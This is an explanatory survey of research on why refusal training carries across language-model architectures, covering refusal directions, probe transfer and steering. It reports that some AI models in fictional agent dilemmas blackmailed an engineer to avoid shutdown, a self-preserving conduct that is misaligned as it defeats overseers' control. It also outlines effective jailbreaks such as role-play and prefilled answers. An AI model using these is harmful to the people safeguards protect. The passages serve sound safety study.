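# Why safety alignment generalises across model architectures: the candidate explanations

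## What it means for safety training to generalise across architectures

Safety alignment is the training that makes a language model behave safely, which in most studies that compare models means refusing harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Developers worked out this training on transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, but it also tends to work on models with quite different designs. A detector built from one model's internal activity sometimes works on a model of another kind, too. There is no accepted theory of why. Theory lags behind practice in most of the field, and *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model theory, calls our understanding of these systems "disproportionately nascent" compared with their engineering success.

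"Generalises across architectures" can mean several things, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another. Telling them apart requires some terminology.

### How the architectures differ

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and predicts the next token. Its architecture is the design of its neural network, especially how the network moves information from one position in the text to another.

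A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier text. At each position, the model computes a query and compares it with a key from every earlier position. The better the match, the more of that position's content (its value) the model copies in. The model keeps all the keys and values, so it can look up any earlier word exactly, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length.

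State-space models, of which the Mamba family is the best known, keep no such record. They carry a hidden state of fixed size and update it token by token. In Falcon-Mamba, a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the update is

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + (Δ_t B_t) x_t

where x_t is the current input and h_t the state. The first term sets how much of the old state survives, and the second how much of the new token enters. Training fixes the matrix A, while the model computes Δ_t and B_t afresh from each input, which lets it write some tokens strongly into the state and nearly skip others.

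A recurrent model is any network that carries a running state forward. State-space models are one kind, though this literature tends to keep the word "recurrent" for others, such as RWKV-6, which blends each token's vector with the previous token's and carries a fading summary forward. Modern recurrent models need far less computation than transformers on long texts, because their computation grows only in proportion to length. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Olmo Hybrid* that the tradeoff is weaker recall. A state of fixed size cannot hold everything, so these models struggle to copy or look up exact passages. Some of them are better at state tracking (following a chain of changes step by step, like a ball under shuffled cups), which transformers cannot do robustly.

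Hybrids mix the two kinds of layer. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, has three recurrent layers, called Gated DeltaNet layers, for every attention layer. In its configuration, a full attention layer would need 512 mebibytes of memory to hold 32,000 tokens, while a DeltaNet layer needs about one mebibyte at any length. This difference in memory use helps explain why several large developers have built hybrids such as Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H.

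Mixture-of-experts models change a different part of the network, the multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. They replace it with many parallel perceptrons, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3 is a transformer of this kind. Because attention, which moves information between positions, can remain unchanged, success on a mixture-of-experts transformer is weaker evidence of generality than success on a Mamba model.

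### What training leaves inside a model

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model is trained on vast amounts of text and, according to Anthropic, learns to simulate every sort of character in it, including villains. In post-training, developers select one of those characters, the helpful assistant. They fine-tune the model on example conversations, then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes the better ones more likely. Most safety alignment happens in post-training.

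Pretraining uses far more data than safety training. Merrill and colleagues pretrained Olmo Hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. One of the most effective safety datasets in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's own models, had 3 million tokens. A model has probably learned most of what it knows about harm before anyone trains it to refuse.

What it knows exists, at any moment, as a representation: the vector (list of numbers) of internal activations that the model computes for an input. Much of the work on refusal looks at the residual stream, a running sum of vectors to which each layer adds its output. For a transformer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write it as

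h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

where h_0 is the vector for the input token and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and perceptron blocks. Falcon-Mamba has a residual stream too, with state-space blocks writing to it in place of attention. So the architectures differ in how they compute the additions and have the adding in common, which is worth remembering when someone reports that their internals look alike.

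A direction is a vector in the same space, and researchers often find that moving along one corresponds to more or less of some concept. The refusal direction is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Suppose a representation had only three numbers (real ones have thousands), with an average of (2, 5, 1) over harmful requests and (3, 1, 1) over harmless ones. The refusal direction is then (−1, 4, 0). To score a new request, multiply its numbers by these weights and add up:

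- A request with representation (2, 4, 3) scores −2 + 16 + 0 = 14.
- A request with representation (3, 1, 5) scores −3 + 4 + 0 = 1.

The two averages themselves score 18 and 1. A threshold halfway between them, at 9.5, flags the first request and lets the second through.

A linear probe is the same kind of weighted sum, except that training chooses the weights to separate labelled examples as well as possible. The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two harmful requests score 14 and 6 and two harmless ones score 8 and 1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

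A high AUROC shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add a direction to the activations and see whether the model refuses more, or remove it and see whether the model answers what it would otherwise refuse. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that their probe's direction detected harm well but did not control refusal when they amplified it, whereas the difference of averages did. Barez and colleagues caution that even when a direction does steer refusal, the model may also encode refusal in other layers or in shapes more complicated than a line.

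### Why refusal, and what it leaves out

Refusal is convenient to study because nearly every chat model does it, every jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safety training) is meant to defeat it, and human or automated judges can usually tell a refusal from an answer. But a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so careful studies also count refusals of innocent requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process.

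But much unsafe behaviour involves no harmful request. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models, placed in fictional dilemmas as agents with tools, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nobody had asked for blackmail, so the models had no request to refuse. Safety training at the time was almost entirely chat conversations without tools. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but the researchers concluded that the gap in coverage was largely to blame for the blackmail. We could therefore find that refusal looks the same in a transformer and a Mamba model without knowing whether either would behave well with access to a company's email account.

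### Three claims that often run together

People who say that safety alignment generalises across architectures may have any of these in mind:

- The recipe claim: the same training recipe produces safe behaviour in each architecture.
- The mechanism claim: separately trained models produce that behaviour by the same internal means.
- The transfer claim: a detector, a direction or a weakness found in one model carries over to another.

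The recipe claim is about outputs. A proper test would train two models that differ only in architecture, give them identical safety training and count each model's refusals. Olmo Hybrid and its transformer counterpart, Olmo 3 7B, come close to this set-up. They have 7.0 billion and 6.8 billion parameters respectively and largely the same training, and Merrill and colleagues applied the Olmo 3 post-training recipe to Olmo Hybrid as a proof of concept. The match is not exact, because they changed some training settings and used the mid-training data of a larger Olmo 3 model. They were interested in capability and efficiency, and did not consider how the change of architecture affects safety.

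Testing the mechanism claim requires examining the models' internals and having a standard for when two mechanisms count as the same. The transfer claim can be true even if the mechanism claim is false. A detector can transfer between two models as long as both represent harmfulness somewhere, even if they use that information differently. A jailbreak might work on both models merely because their training data have the same gap.

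Transfer can also fail between models that differ only in their coordinates. For example, a twin of the three-number model might store the same numbers in another order, so that (2, 4, 3) becomes (4, 3, 2). The original weights (−1, 4, 0) give the twin's version of the harmful request a score of 8, which is under the threshold, so the detector misses it. Reordering the weights in the same way, to (4, 0, −1), restores the score to 14. Researchers studying real models have to estimate this mapping from examples, as Bosco and Srinivasan did when they rotated a transformer's harm probe into a state-space model. Success with a more flexible mapping is weaker evidence, because a flexible enough mapping can create a detector that didn't exist before.

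Transfer is also a matter of degree. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes moving safety monitors between model families without any labelled examples from the target model. The method keeps only the part of the representation that an existing bank of probes can read, so a concept that the bank covers poorly tends to be lost. The paper interprets the results as "partial portability" and does not suggest using a transferred monitor without further checks.

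Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also distinguish methods that transfer from conclusions that transfer. The procedure for finding a refusal direction might work on every new architecture even if the direction had to be found from scratch each time. That may be good enough for an engineer, but it is weak evidence that the models share a representation. Most of the research they survey covers only transformers, so for many findings nobody has checked either kind of transfer.

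### The same behaviour by different means

On at least one simple task, associative recall, models can behave alike but work differently inside. The model sees a list of key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and has to produce its value. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) reports that transformers and a model called Based solved the task fully. Mamba and DeltaNet, both recurrent designs, nearly solved it, and two older designs failed.

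Interventions on the internals then showed how each model solved the task. The transformers used induction, a mechanism that links each key to the value after it as the model processes the text, so that the value can be looked up when the key reappears. Mamba, a state-space model, also used induction, but in its short convolutions (small filters that combine a few neighbouring tokens) rather than in its state-space component. Other state-space models seemed to compute the association only at the last position, in a single layer. Each architecture learned the same mechanism as before on a harder, hierarchical retrieval task, which makes it less likely that the differences were an accident of one task.

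This result shows that the recipe claim could hold without the mechanism claim, though it concerns recall and so cannot show how any model refuses. The difference would matter in practice. For example, one model might refuse because it detects the harm in a request, and another because it reacts to suspicious wording. The two could get the same score on a standard test, but a politely worded attack would get past only the second.

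### Same algorithm or same representation

The mechanism claim is also hard to apply to Mamba and the transformer in that experiment. They used the same algorithm in different components, so whether they used "the same internal means" depends on how detailed the comparison is. The idea that separately trained networks develop similar internals is called universality, and Barez and colleagues divide it into two forms. Weak universality is the claim that models converge on the same algorithms or patterns of computation, even if they encode them differently. Strong universality is the claim that their representations also converge on a common form.

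The weak version has better evidence than the strong version. Researchers have repeatedly found similar attention patterns, features and circuits (groups of components that together carry out a computation) in different models and at different scales. Support for the strong version comes mostly from measures of how similar two models' representations are, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

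If only weak universality holds, researchers could expect to find some comparable refusal mechanism in a new architecture, but they would have to locate it, and a full account of one model might not apply to the next. If strong universality holds, they could transfer a probe or direction between models after a modest change of coordinates. A successful transfer is some evidence for strong universality, but only for the concept transferred, because two models could represent harmfulness similarly and most other concepts differently.

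### New designs and new situations

Generalisation across architectures is separate from generalisation across situations, in which safety training on some situations makes a single model behave well in others. Writing on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

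Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining to misbehave in dilemmas very like those in their test, and misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised users who faced dilemmas themselves, did as well on the test and better on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

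So a training recipe can generalise well across architectures but poorly across situations. For example, it might teach five kinds of network to refuse the same narrow range of requests, but leave all five unsafe outside that range. Sharkey and colleagues raise a related worry that harmlessness training may make only shallow changes, which further training can easily undo. If so, part of the task is to explain why training makes the same shallow change in such different networks, which may be easier than explaining why they would all acquire the same values.

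### Five candidate explanations

The explanations do not all address the same claim. A common training objective could account for the recipe claim but would imply little about internals, which convergence and identifiability address directly. More than one of these explanations could be true.

- Convergent representations: capable models trained to predict the same world come to represent it in similar ways, harm included, so safety training has the same thing to work with in each.
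- Identifiability: under certain mathematical conditions a model's outputs largely determine its internal representations, so models that behave alike must also be alike inside, whatever their architecture.
- Shared data and lineage: models learn from overlapping text, and often from one another's outputs or weights, so they pick up the same refusals from the same places.
- A shared preference for simple solutions: networks of every design favour simple ways of fitting their training data, and one general signal for harm is a simpler basis for refusing than a long list of special cases.
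- A shared training objective: predicting the next token, and then earning reward for good answers, makes the same demands on any network, and these demands shape the result more than the architecture does.

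## What has been found across architectures and what a theory must explain

The most direct evidence comes from Bosco and Srinivasan, who tested whether a harm detector built inside a transformer would work inside models with little or no attention. Their results support a similarity between architectures, but a narrower one than they claim when they conclude that refusal is "one representation". Other researchers have studied where refusal is located in mixture-of-experts models, what a refusal direction responds to, and how safe different models are in practice. A theory has to explain all of these findings, some of which are in tension with each other.

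### Carrying a harm detector into another architecture

Bosco and Srinivasan used five main models, each with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1 and Mistral are transformers. The other three are Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6, and Zamba2, a hybrid made mostly of Mamba layers, with attention at 13 of its 81 layers.

To compare two models, they gave both the same harmful and harmless prompts (250 in most cases) and recorded each model's activation vector for each prompt. This paired Llama's representation of a prompt with Falcon-Mamba's representation of the same prompt. They then looked for a map from the first to the second, used it to transfer the transformer's harm probe, and checked whether the probe could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

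A flexible linear map can create a false match by merging directions. For example, the map from (a, b) to (a + b, 0) sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the first axis. If the target model represents harm on that axis, two unrelated source directions will both match it as an artefact of the map. A milder version of this happened in practice. The usual measure of agreement between two directions is their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, but after flexible mapping, some random source directions had cosines as high as 0.515 with the target's own refusal direction.

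For the main test, therefore, they allowed only a rotation:

R = the matrix that minimises ‖R X_s − X_t‖, subject to RᵀR = I

X_s and X_t hold the source's and the target's activations, with one column per prompt. The condition RᵀR = I means that R preserves every length and angle, so it can rotate or reflect the activations but cannot merge perpendicular directions. The exact solution is R = UVᵀ, which comes from taking the singular value decomposition X_t X_sᵀ = UΣVᵀ and dropping Σ, which holds the amounts of stretching.

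The rotated probes worked almost perfectly on ordinary prompts. The table gives AUROC for each target model. The last column shows the results when the rotation was deliberately fitted on mismatched prompts, with one model's activations for one prompt paired with the other model's activations for a different prompt.

| Target model | Transformer's probe, rotated in | Target's own probe | Rotation fitted on mismatched prompts |
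|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| RWKV-6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Zamba2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Perfect scores on easy prompts are weak evidence that two models are alike, because many different detectors could get them. Bosco and Srinivasan ran a harder test on XSTest, a benchmark of unsafe prompts and similarly worded safe ones, sorted into categories. They left out one of eight categories at a time, fitted the probes and the rotation on the other seven, and tested on the missing one. On the hardest category, discrimination, Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 and the transported probe 0.75. Across all eight categories, both probes averaged 0.95, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99. The researchers argue that a map that had only found the target's harm axis would not reproduce which categories are hard for the target.

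This is good evidence that the models arrange these prompts in similar ways. But a rotation is a looser constraint than it sounds, for several reasons:

- Given any two directions, some rotation carries one to the other. Moving a single probe successfully therefore proves little unless other things match too, which is why the category test matters more than the scores of 1.00.
- A rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama and Falcon-Mamba, has about 8.4 million adjustable angles. A few hundred prompts can fix only a small part of it. The match covers the region that harmful and harmless prompts occupy, and the rest of the space is untested.
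- The researchers first rescaled every dimension to a common spread. Without this step, the rotated refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.68 (from Llama) or 0.35 (from Mistral) to Falcon-Mamba's own. With it, the figure was 0.998. So the match holds up to a rotation and a rescaling.
- A random mismatch pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones, which would ruin the rotation even if the models agreed about nothing except which prompts are harmful. Shuffling only within each group would be a stricter control.

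Some categories may also be hard for any detector trained only on the other seven. Both probes would then perform poorly on those categories because of the prompts, whether or not the models shared much geometry.

The researchers also ran a causal test, in which the target refused less often after they removed the transported direction than after they removed a random one. The difference was clear in Falcon-Mamba and at Zamba2's Mamba layers, weaker in RWKV-6, and not statistically decisive at Zamba2's attention layers. This is stronger evidence than similarity alone because it shows that the matched direction plays some part in behaviour. RWKV-6 and Zamba2 each have only one safety-trained release at this size, so the weak results could reflect either the architecture or the particular model.

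A separate experiment tested whether transfer helps when labels are scarce. It compared two uses of 64 labelled prompts for Falcon-Mamba: fitting a new direction from scratch, and fitting a map to bring over a direction already learned from plentiful data in Llama. On a category of harm not used to fit either direction, with the false alarm rate held at 5%, the transferred direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the new one caught 62.8%. On familiar categories, both were near perfect, so transfer gave no advantage. The experiment shows that transfer can save labelling effort, but it doesn't add to the evidence for a shared representation because it used the flexible map.

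### Where refusal sits in each architecture

The harm signal matched across models, but researchers had to look for a usable refusal direction in a different component of each. Bosco and Srinivasan call this location the write site, the point just before a layer's output joins the residual stream. The write site is the output of the attention block in a transformer and of the state-space block in Falcon-Mamba. RWKV-6 has one in each of its two sub-blocks, and Zamba2 has them at both its attention and its Mamba layers.

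One experiment estimated a refusal direction at each write site and amplified it whenever a detector flagged the prompt. Under one common jailbreak, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 5% in Falcon-Mamba, from 98% to 14% in Mistral and from 47.5% to 27.5in RWKV-6. Amplifying a direction estimated in the residual stream usually produced repetitive nonsense instead of refusals, except within a narrow range of strengths. These results are for 64-token answers. At 256 tokens, most of Falcon-Mamba's steered answers were incoherent, so the experiment is better evidence about what controls refusal than about how to defend a model.

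The result depended much more on where the researchers measured the refusal direction than on where they applied the push. With the direction and strength held fixed, pushing at Falcon-Mamba's write site and pushing in its residual stream both left attack success at 6%. The place of measurement probably matters because the residual stream adds up many signals, so refusal gets mixed with others there. In the two transformers, the refusal direction measured in the residual stream pointed a similar way to the direction that role-play jailbreaks add to a prompt, with cosines between 0.52 and 0.76. At the attention output, the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

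A probe can read harm from a component that doesn't control refusal. In Falcon-Mamba, a probe read harm from the step size Δ with an AUROC of 0.95. Yet when the researchers replaced Δ with a constant, the model refused about as often as before, and harm was just as readable at the block's output. The information evidently reaches the output by more than one route. Comparing architectures with probes alone could therefore mislead, because the probes might match at components that don't control refusal.

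Refusal is more spread out in mixture-of-experts models. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Despite the routing, a single direction in the residual stream strongly affected refusal in all three. They then estimated directions from the outputs of individual experts. The best single expert recovered 78% of the full effect on average when any layer and token position could be used, but only 54% at the same layer and position as the full direction. Much of the signal is therefore available from one expert, but the attention block and earlier layers also contribute.

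Earlier studies found "safety experts", which the router chooses more often for harmful prompts, and reported that forcing or blocking them changed refusal modestly. Marbut and colleagues found that these experts were not a reliable guide to where the effective directions lay. The router might choose an expert more often for harmful prompts simply because that expert handles the vocabulary of chemistry or crime.

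Routing can still matter for safety even if it doesn't show where refusal is. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares several ways of applying safety training. Training only the router made the model use its known harmful experts less, but attackers found other routes and refusal failed. Training only the experts was also inadequate. Alternating between the two worked best. Ordinary fine-tuning of every parameter also made the models highly resistant to attack, but they refused far too many innocent requests and performed worse in general. The recipe claim therefore needs to be qualified, because a recipe can produce refusal in a new architecture but have much worse side effects there.

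These results don't fit the write-site rule well. Bosco and Srinivasan got better directions from a layer's fresh output than from the residual stream, while Marbut and colleagues got better ones from the residual stream than from experts' fresh outputs. The two experiments are hard to compare because they used different models, and the first strengthened refusal while the second weakened it. But the rule is an observed pattern without a theoretical derivation, and it may not hold for every design.

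### Does the direction track danger?

These directions might track the style and grammatical form of a request rather than its danger. "Explain how to forge a passport" is a command, while "Forged passports often have flaws in the paper" is a statement. Test sets of harmful prompts are full of blunt commands. If the harmless prompts are more varied, the difference between the two averages will reflect the form of the sentences as well as their harm. Finding this direction in five models might then show only that every language model learns to recognise commands, which is much less surprising than a shared concept of danger.

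Bosco and Srinivasan have a partial answer. They generated pairs of harmful and harmless prompts from the same sentence templates, with actions of matching length. A probe limited to surface features scored 0.54 on these pairs, barely better than guessing. The harm probe at Falcon-Mamba's write site scored 0.99, so it was using something other than the form of the sentence.

However, this control applies only to the probe. The researchers computed the refusal direction, a different vector, from harmful prompts and general everyday instructions without matching them in this way, so it could contain a good deal of register even if the probe contains none. The control also keeps register the same within each pair, so it can't show what happens when the register changes and the danger does not.

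Direct evidence also shows that detectors can learn the wrong thing. When the researchers trained detectors only on plain prompts, those in both transformers and at both of Zamba2's write sites fired on every harmless prompt wrapped in a jailbreak template, because they had learned to recognise the template. RWKV-6's detector did not have this problem. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to the training data fixed the problem in the other detectors, except at Zamba2's Mamba layers.

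Alternatively, the direction may partly represent the decision to decline, whatever the reason. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety reasons. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set might include a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, which the model cannot know, and a request for a real private person's number, which it should not give, along with an answerable version of each.

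In all three transformer families that Son and colleagues tested, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had peak cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that earlier layers determine that the model will refuse and later layers determine the reason. If so, much of what people call the refusal direction would be common to any polite refusal, whatever the reason for it.

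Still, models can represent harm without having learned to refuse harmful requests. Bosco and Srinivasan could detect harm from the step size in five base Mamba models, which had no post-training, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99. In Codestral-Mamba, a coding model with only light safety training, a probe detected harm perfectly, yet the model rarely refused harmful requests, and amplifying its refusal direction never made it refuse coherently. So pretraining seems to supply the ability to recognise harmful requests, and safety training has to connect this ability to refusal. A theory must therefore explain both why different architectures learn similar representations of harm and why safety training uses those representations in similar ways, and an explanation of the first may well not explain the second.

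### Unequal safety and common weaknesses

Language models differ in how safe they are, whereas we would expect them to be about equally safe if refusal were a simple consequence of how they represent the world. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. It used five sets of harmful prompts, 56 jailbreak techniques, and attacks that imitate the opening of a model's own reasoning. The safest families were GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3. The least safe were Seed-OSS, Mistral v0.3 and the models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model. GPT-OSS-20B, the safest model tested, beat others by up to 55% on average.

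The three safest models were all mixtures of experts that reason before they answer. Li and colleagues don't credit the architecture for this, because the companies that made the models also differ in their data, training methods and the effort they put into safety. Some ordinary transformers, such as Gemma-3-27B, were safer than much larger mixtures of experts. Size didn't predict safety either, since larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in several others.

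Comparisons within one architecture are more informative. The instruction-following and reasoning versions of Qwen3-Next share a base model but differ markedly in safety. DeepSeek trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct further on R1 outputs without changing its architecture, and the success rate of one attack rose from 7.9% to 58.6% on one set of prompts. Post-training alone can evidently make a very large difference. The effect of architecture could be small or hidden by differences in post-training, and we cannot tell which from this comparison. Every model in it also uses attention in at least some layers, so we cannot draw conclusions from it about pure state-space models.

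The scoring also affects the ranking. Li and colleagues took each model's worst result across the attacks on its reasoning, and counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful. They did not penalise refusals of innocent requests, so some of the models ranked safest may be over-cautious.

Role-play, injected instructions and adversarial strings found by automated search were the most effective jailbreaks across model sizes, architectures and reasoning modes. The models were also commonly vulnerable when an attacker could supply the opening words of their answer. This multiplied the average attack success rate by 3.4 in models answering without extended reasoning. Li and colleagues attribute this weakness to training, in which developers teach models to refuse harmful text in the user's message but seldom to treat text that appears to be their own as a possible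 attack.

That explanation attributes the weakness to a gap in training data that many developers happen to share, and the results for commercial models in the same study fit it. Attacks of this kind raised the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from about 2% to 76% on one set of prompts, but left GPT-5.2 at 0.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 below 4%. The weakness is therefore avoidable in language models. Individual models also have their own weaknesses. For example, encoded text was unusually effective against the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next.

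Role-play was the hardest case for Bosco and Srinivasan as well. In Falcon-Mamba, they could defend against it by amplifying refusal while suppressing a second direction that the role-play prompt adds. The same defence failed in RWKV-6 and Zamba2, for different reasons. In RWKV-6, the detector missed the role-play prompts altogether. A detector transferred from Llama missed them too, though it had caught almost all of the same requests in plain form. A transferred detector can therefore keep its blind spots, and agreement between two detectors is weak evidence that they are right when both rely on the same signal.

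### Requirements for a theory

A satisfactory theory would have to do the following:

1. Explain why refusal training works in networks that move information by attention, by a state-space update, by other kinds of recurrence, or by a mixture. Anything that depends on the details of attention cannot be the whole answer, whereas the residual stream, which all these designs have, could be part of it.

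2. Explain why representations of harm match after a rotation and rescaling. It isn't enough to say that every capable model can recognise harm, since two models could do so while disagreeing about which requests are borderline. The theory should account for the category-by-category agreement, and for the presence of the signal in models with no refusal training. It should also say whether the match extends to concepts unrelated to harm, which general measures of similarity between models can help to test.

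3. Allow the sites to differ. Models write a usable refusal signal in different components, and a mixture of experts spreads it unevenly. A theory that predicted identical circuits would be false, while one that predicted only identical behaviour would leave the matching representations unexplained.

4. Explain the common weaknesses. If models converged on an accurate concept of danger, a change of wording or a fictional setting should not fool so many of them. Perhaps they converge on a cruder signal, or perhaps they share the concept but also share gaps in the training that connects it to refusal. These possibilities call for different remedies.

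5. Explain the variation between models, including models with the same architecture and the same base. Whatever pretraining makes available, post-training can use it well or badly, and later training can undo the result. A theory that made robust refusal inevitable would be refuted by Codestral-Mamba and by the distilled version of Llama.

6. Predict where generalisation will fail. We already know of some failures, such as the role-play remedy that worked in only one of three non-transformer models, but nobody had a theory that forecast them. Useful predictions would concern a model whose pretraining text contained little about harm, a network without a residual stream, or a diffusion language model, which generates text without predicting one token after another. If a theory could accommodate either outcome in each of these cases, it would give a developer no reason to trust safety training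 in the next architecture.

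## Convergence on a shared representation of the world

Bosco and Srinivasan found that a rotation could transfer a harm detector from a transformer to models with other architectures. Perhaps this works because all these models learned about the same world. Harmful and harmless requests differ in ways that matter for predicting text, so any model that predicts text well enough might learn to represent the difference, whatever its architecture. This is a special case of the idea that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world, and researchers have debated and tested that broader idea far more.

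### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it are like two shadows of one scene. On this hypothesis, a vision model trained on such photographs and a language model trained on such sentences would represent the same things as similar to each other, if both models were good enough.

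Huh and colleagues suggested three causes:

- **Many tasks leave few adequate representations.** A model that only has to tell cats from dogs can do so in countless ways. A model that must also name breeds, describe behaviour and answer veterinary questions has fewer options. Predicting internet text amounts to a vast number of tasks at once.
- **Larger models can reach them.** If a best representation exists, small models may be unable to express it and may settle for different approximations. Large models are more likely to be able to express it, even if their architectures differ.
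- **Simplicity narrows the choice.** A large model could also fit its data in a needlessly complicated way of its own. But networks tend to find simple solutions, and there are fewer of those.

Huh and colleagues argued for these causes but did not measure them. They compared existing models rather than training models that differed only in the number of tasks, in size or in their preference for simplicity.

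The argument from model size is the most directly relevant to architecture because it implies that design differences matter less as models grow. It assumes that both designs can express the best representation. That assumption is doubtful for exact recall of long texts, which a fixed-size state cannot support, but recognising a harmful request probably doesn't require such recall.

The argument from many tasks is incomplete because a network can often rearrange its internal representation and undo the rearrangement in a later layer without changing its outputs. Adding tasks may then restrict what the network does without restricting how it represents things. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) gives a solvable example, a simple linear network in which separately trained models can converge perfectly even though most equally good solutions are not shared. In such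 a case, something about training other than success at the task must favour the shared solutions.

Huh and colleagues also gave a proof for an idealised learner. It sees pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data, its representations f satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other and c is a constant. If two things occur together eight times as often as chance, every such learner gives them a similarity of log 8, about 2.1, plus its constant. The right-hand side depends only on the statistics of the world, so learners that observe the same world must agree on all similarities.

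The proof requires a one-to-one match between observations and events. Captions and photographs do not meet this condition, and Huh and colleagues accept that no image could convey a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". This objection is weaker for two language models, since both learn from text. However, the proof covers learners that compare pairs of observations, and most language models predict the next token. The hypothesis also concerns only general-purpose systems. A system built for one narrow task might do better with a shortcut that other systems don't use.

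### From a shared world to a shared concept of harm

Huh and colleagues drew out consequences for false statements and bias, and extending the hypothesis to refusal takes several further steps. If pretraining gives every capable model a similar concept of harm, then post-training need only attach refusal to it. The same training recipe would then work in a transformer and a Mamba model because most of the work was already done. The argument depends on four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven:

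1. *Capable models represent text in similar ways.* Researchers have measured this many times, but they disagree about how deep the similarity goes.
2. *What they share includes harm.* Bosco and Srinivasan's measurements support this. It does not follow from the first claim, because two models could agree about most topics and still differ about which requests are dangerous.
3. *Post-training attaches refusal to the existing concept and does not build a new one.* This is mostly argued. It is plausible because safety training uses so little data and because removing the harm direction reduced refusals, but neither fact shows what post-training changed.
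4. *The attachment is about equally easy in every architecture.* This is purely an argument. The main evidence for it is that refusal training works in many architectures, which is the fact we are trying to explain.

If this argument is right, removing most discussion of harm from a model's pretraining text should make the usual safety training less effective, because the model would have a weaker concept of harm to link refusal to. It might learn to refuse the requests in the training set but not unfamiliar ones.

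Some philosophers accept that models share structure but doubt that it reflects reality. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out that the structure might come from the algorithms that produce the representations, or from the data, all of which humans generated. A human origin is not a serious problem for safety, since developers want models to share a human concept of harm, but it does weaken the Platonic explanation. Models may agree because they were trained on similar human text, in which case we need not suppose that any sufficiently capable learner would reach the same representation.

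### How to measure agreement

Because two models represent inputs in different coordinates, researchers give both models the same inputs and compare how each represents the relationships among them. The two most common measures are mutual nearest-neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment (CKA).

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap asks whether the same inputs are close together in both models. For each of n inputs, list its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, then work out what share of the two lists is the same:

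overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k, summed over inputs i = 1 to n

Here N_A(i) is the set of neighbours of input i in model A. Suppose that two models each represented a request by a single number, and take k = 1:

| Request | Position in A | Nearest in A | Position in B | Nearest in B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a bomb | 0 | Make a poison | 0 | Make a poison | Yes |
| Make a poison | 1 | Build a bomb | 2 | Build a bomb | Yes |
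| Pick a lock | 3 | Make a poison | 5 | Fix a hinge | No |
| Fix a hinge | 7 | Bake bread | 6 | Pick a lock | No |
| Bake bread | 8 | Fix a hinge | 9 | Fix a hinge | Yes |

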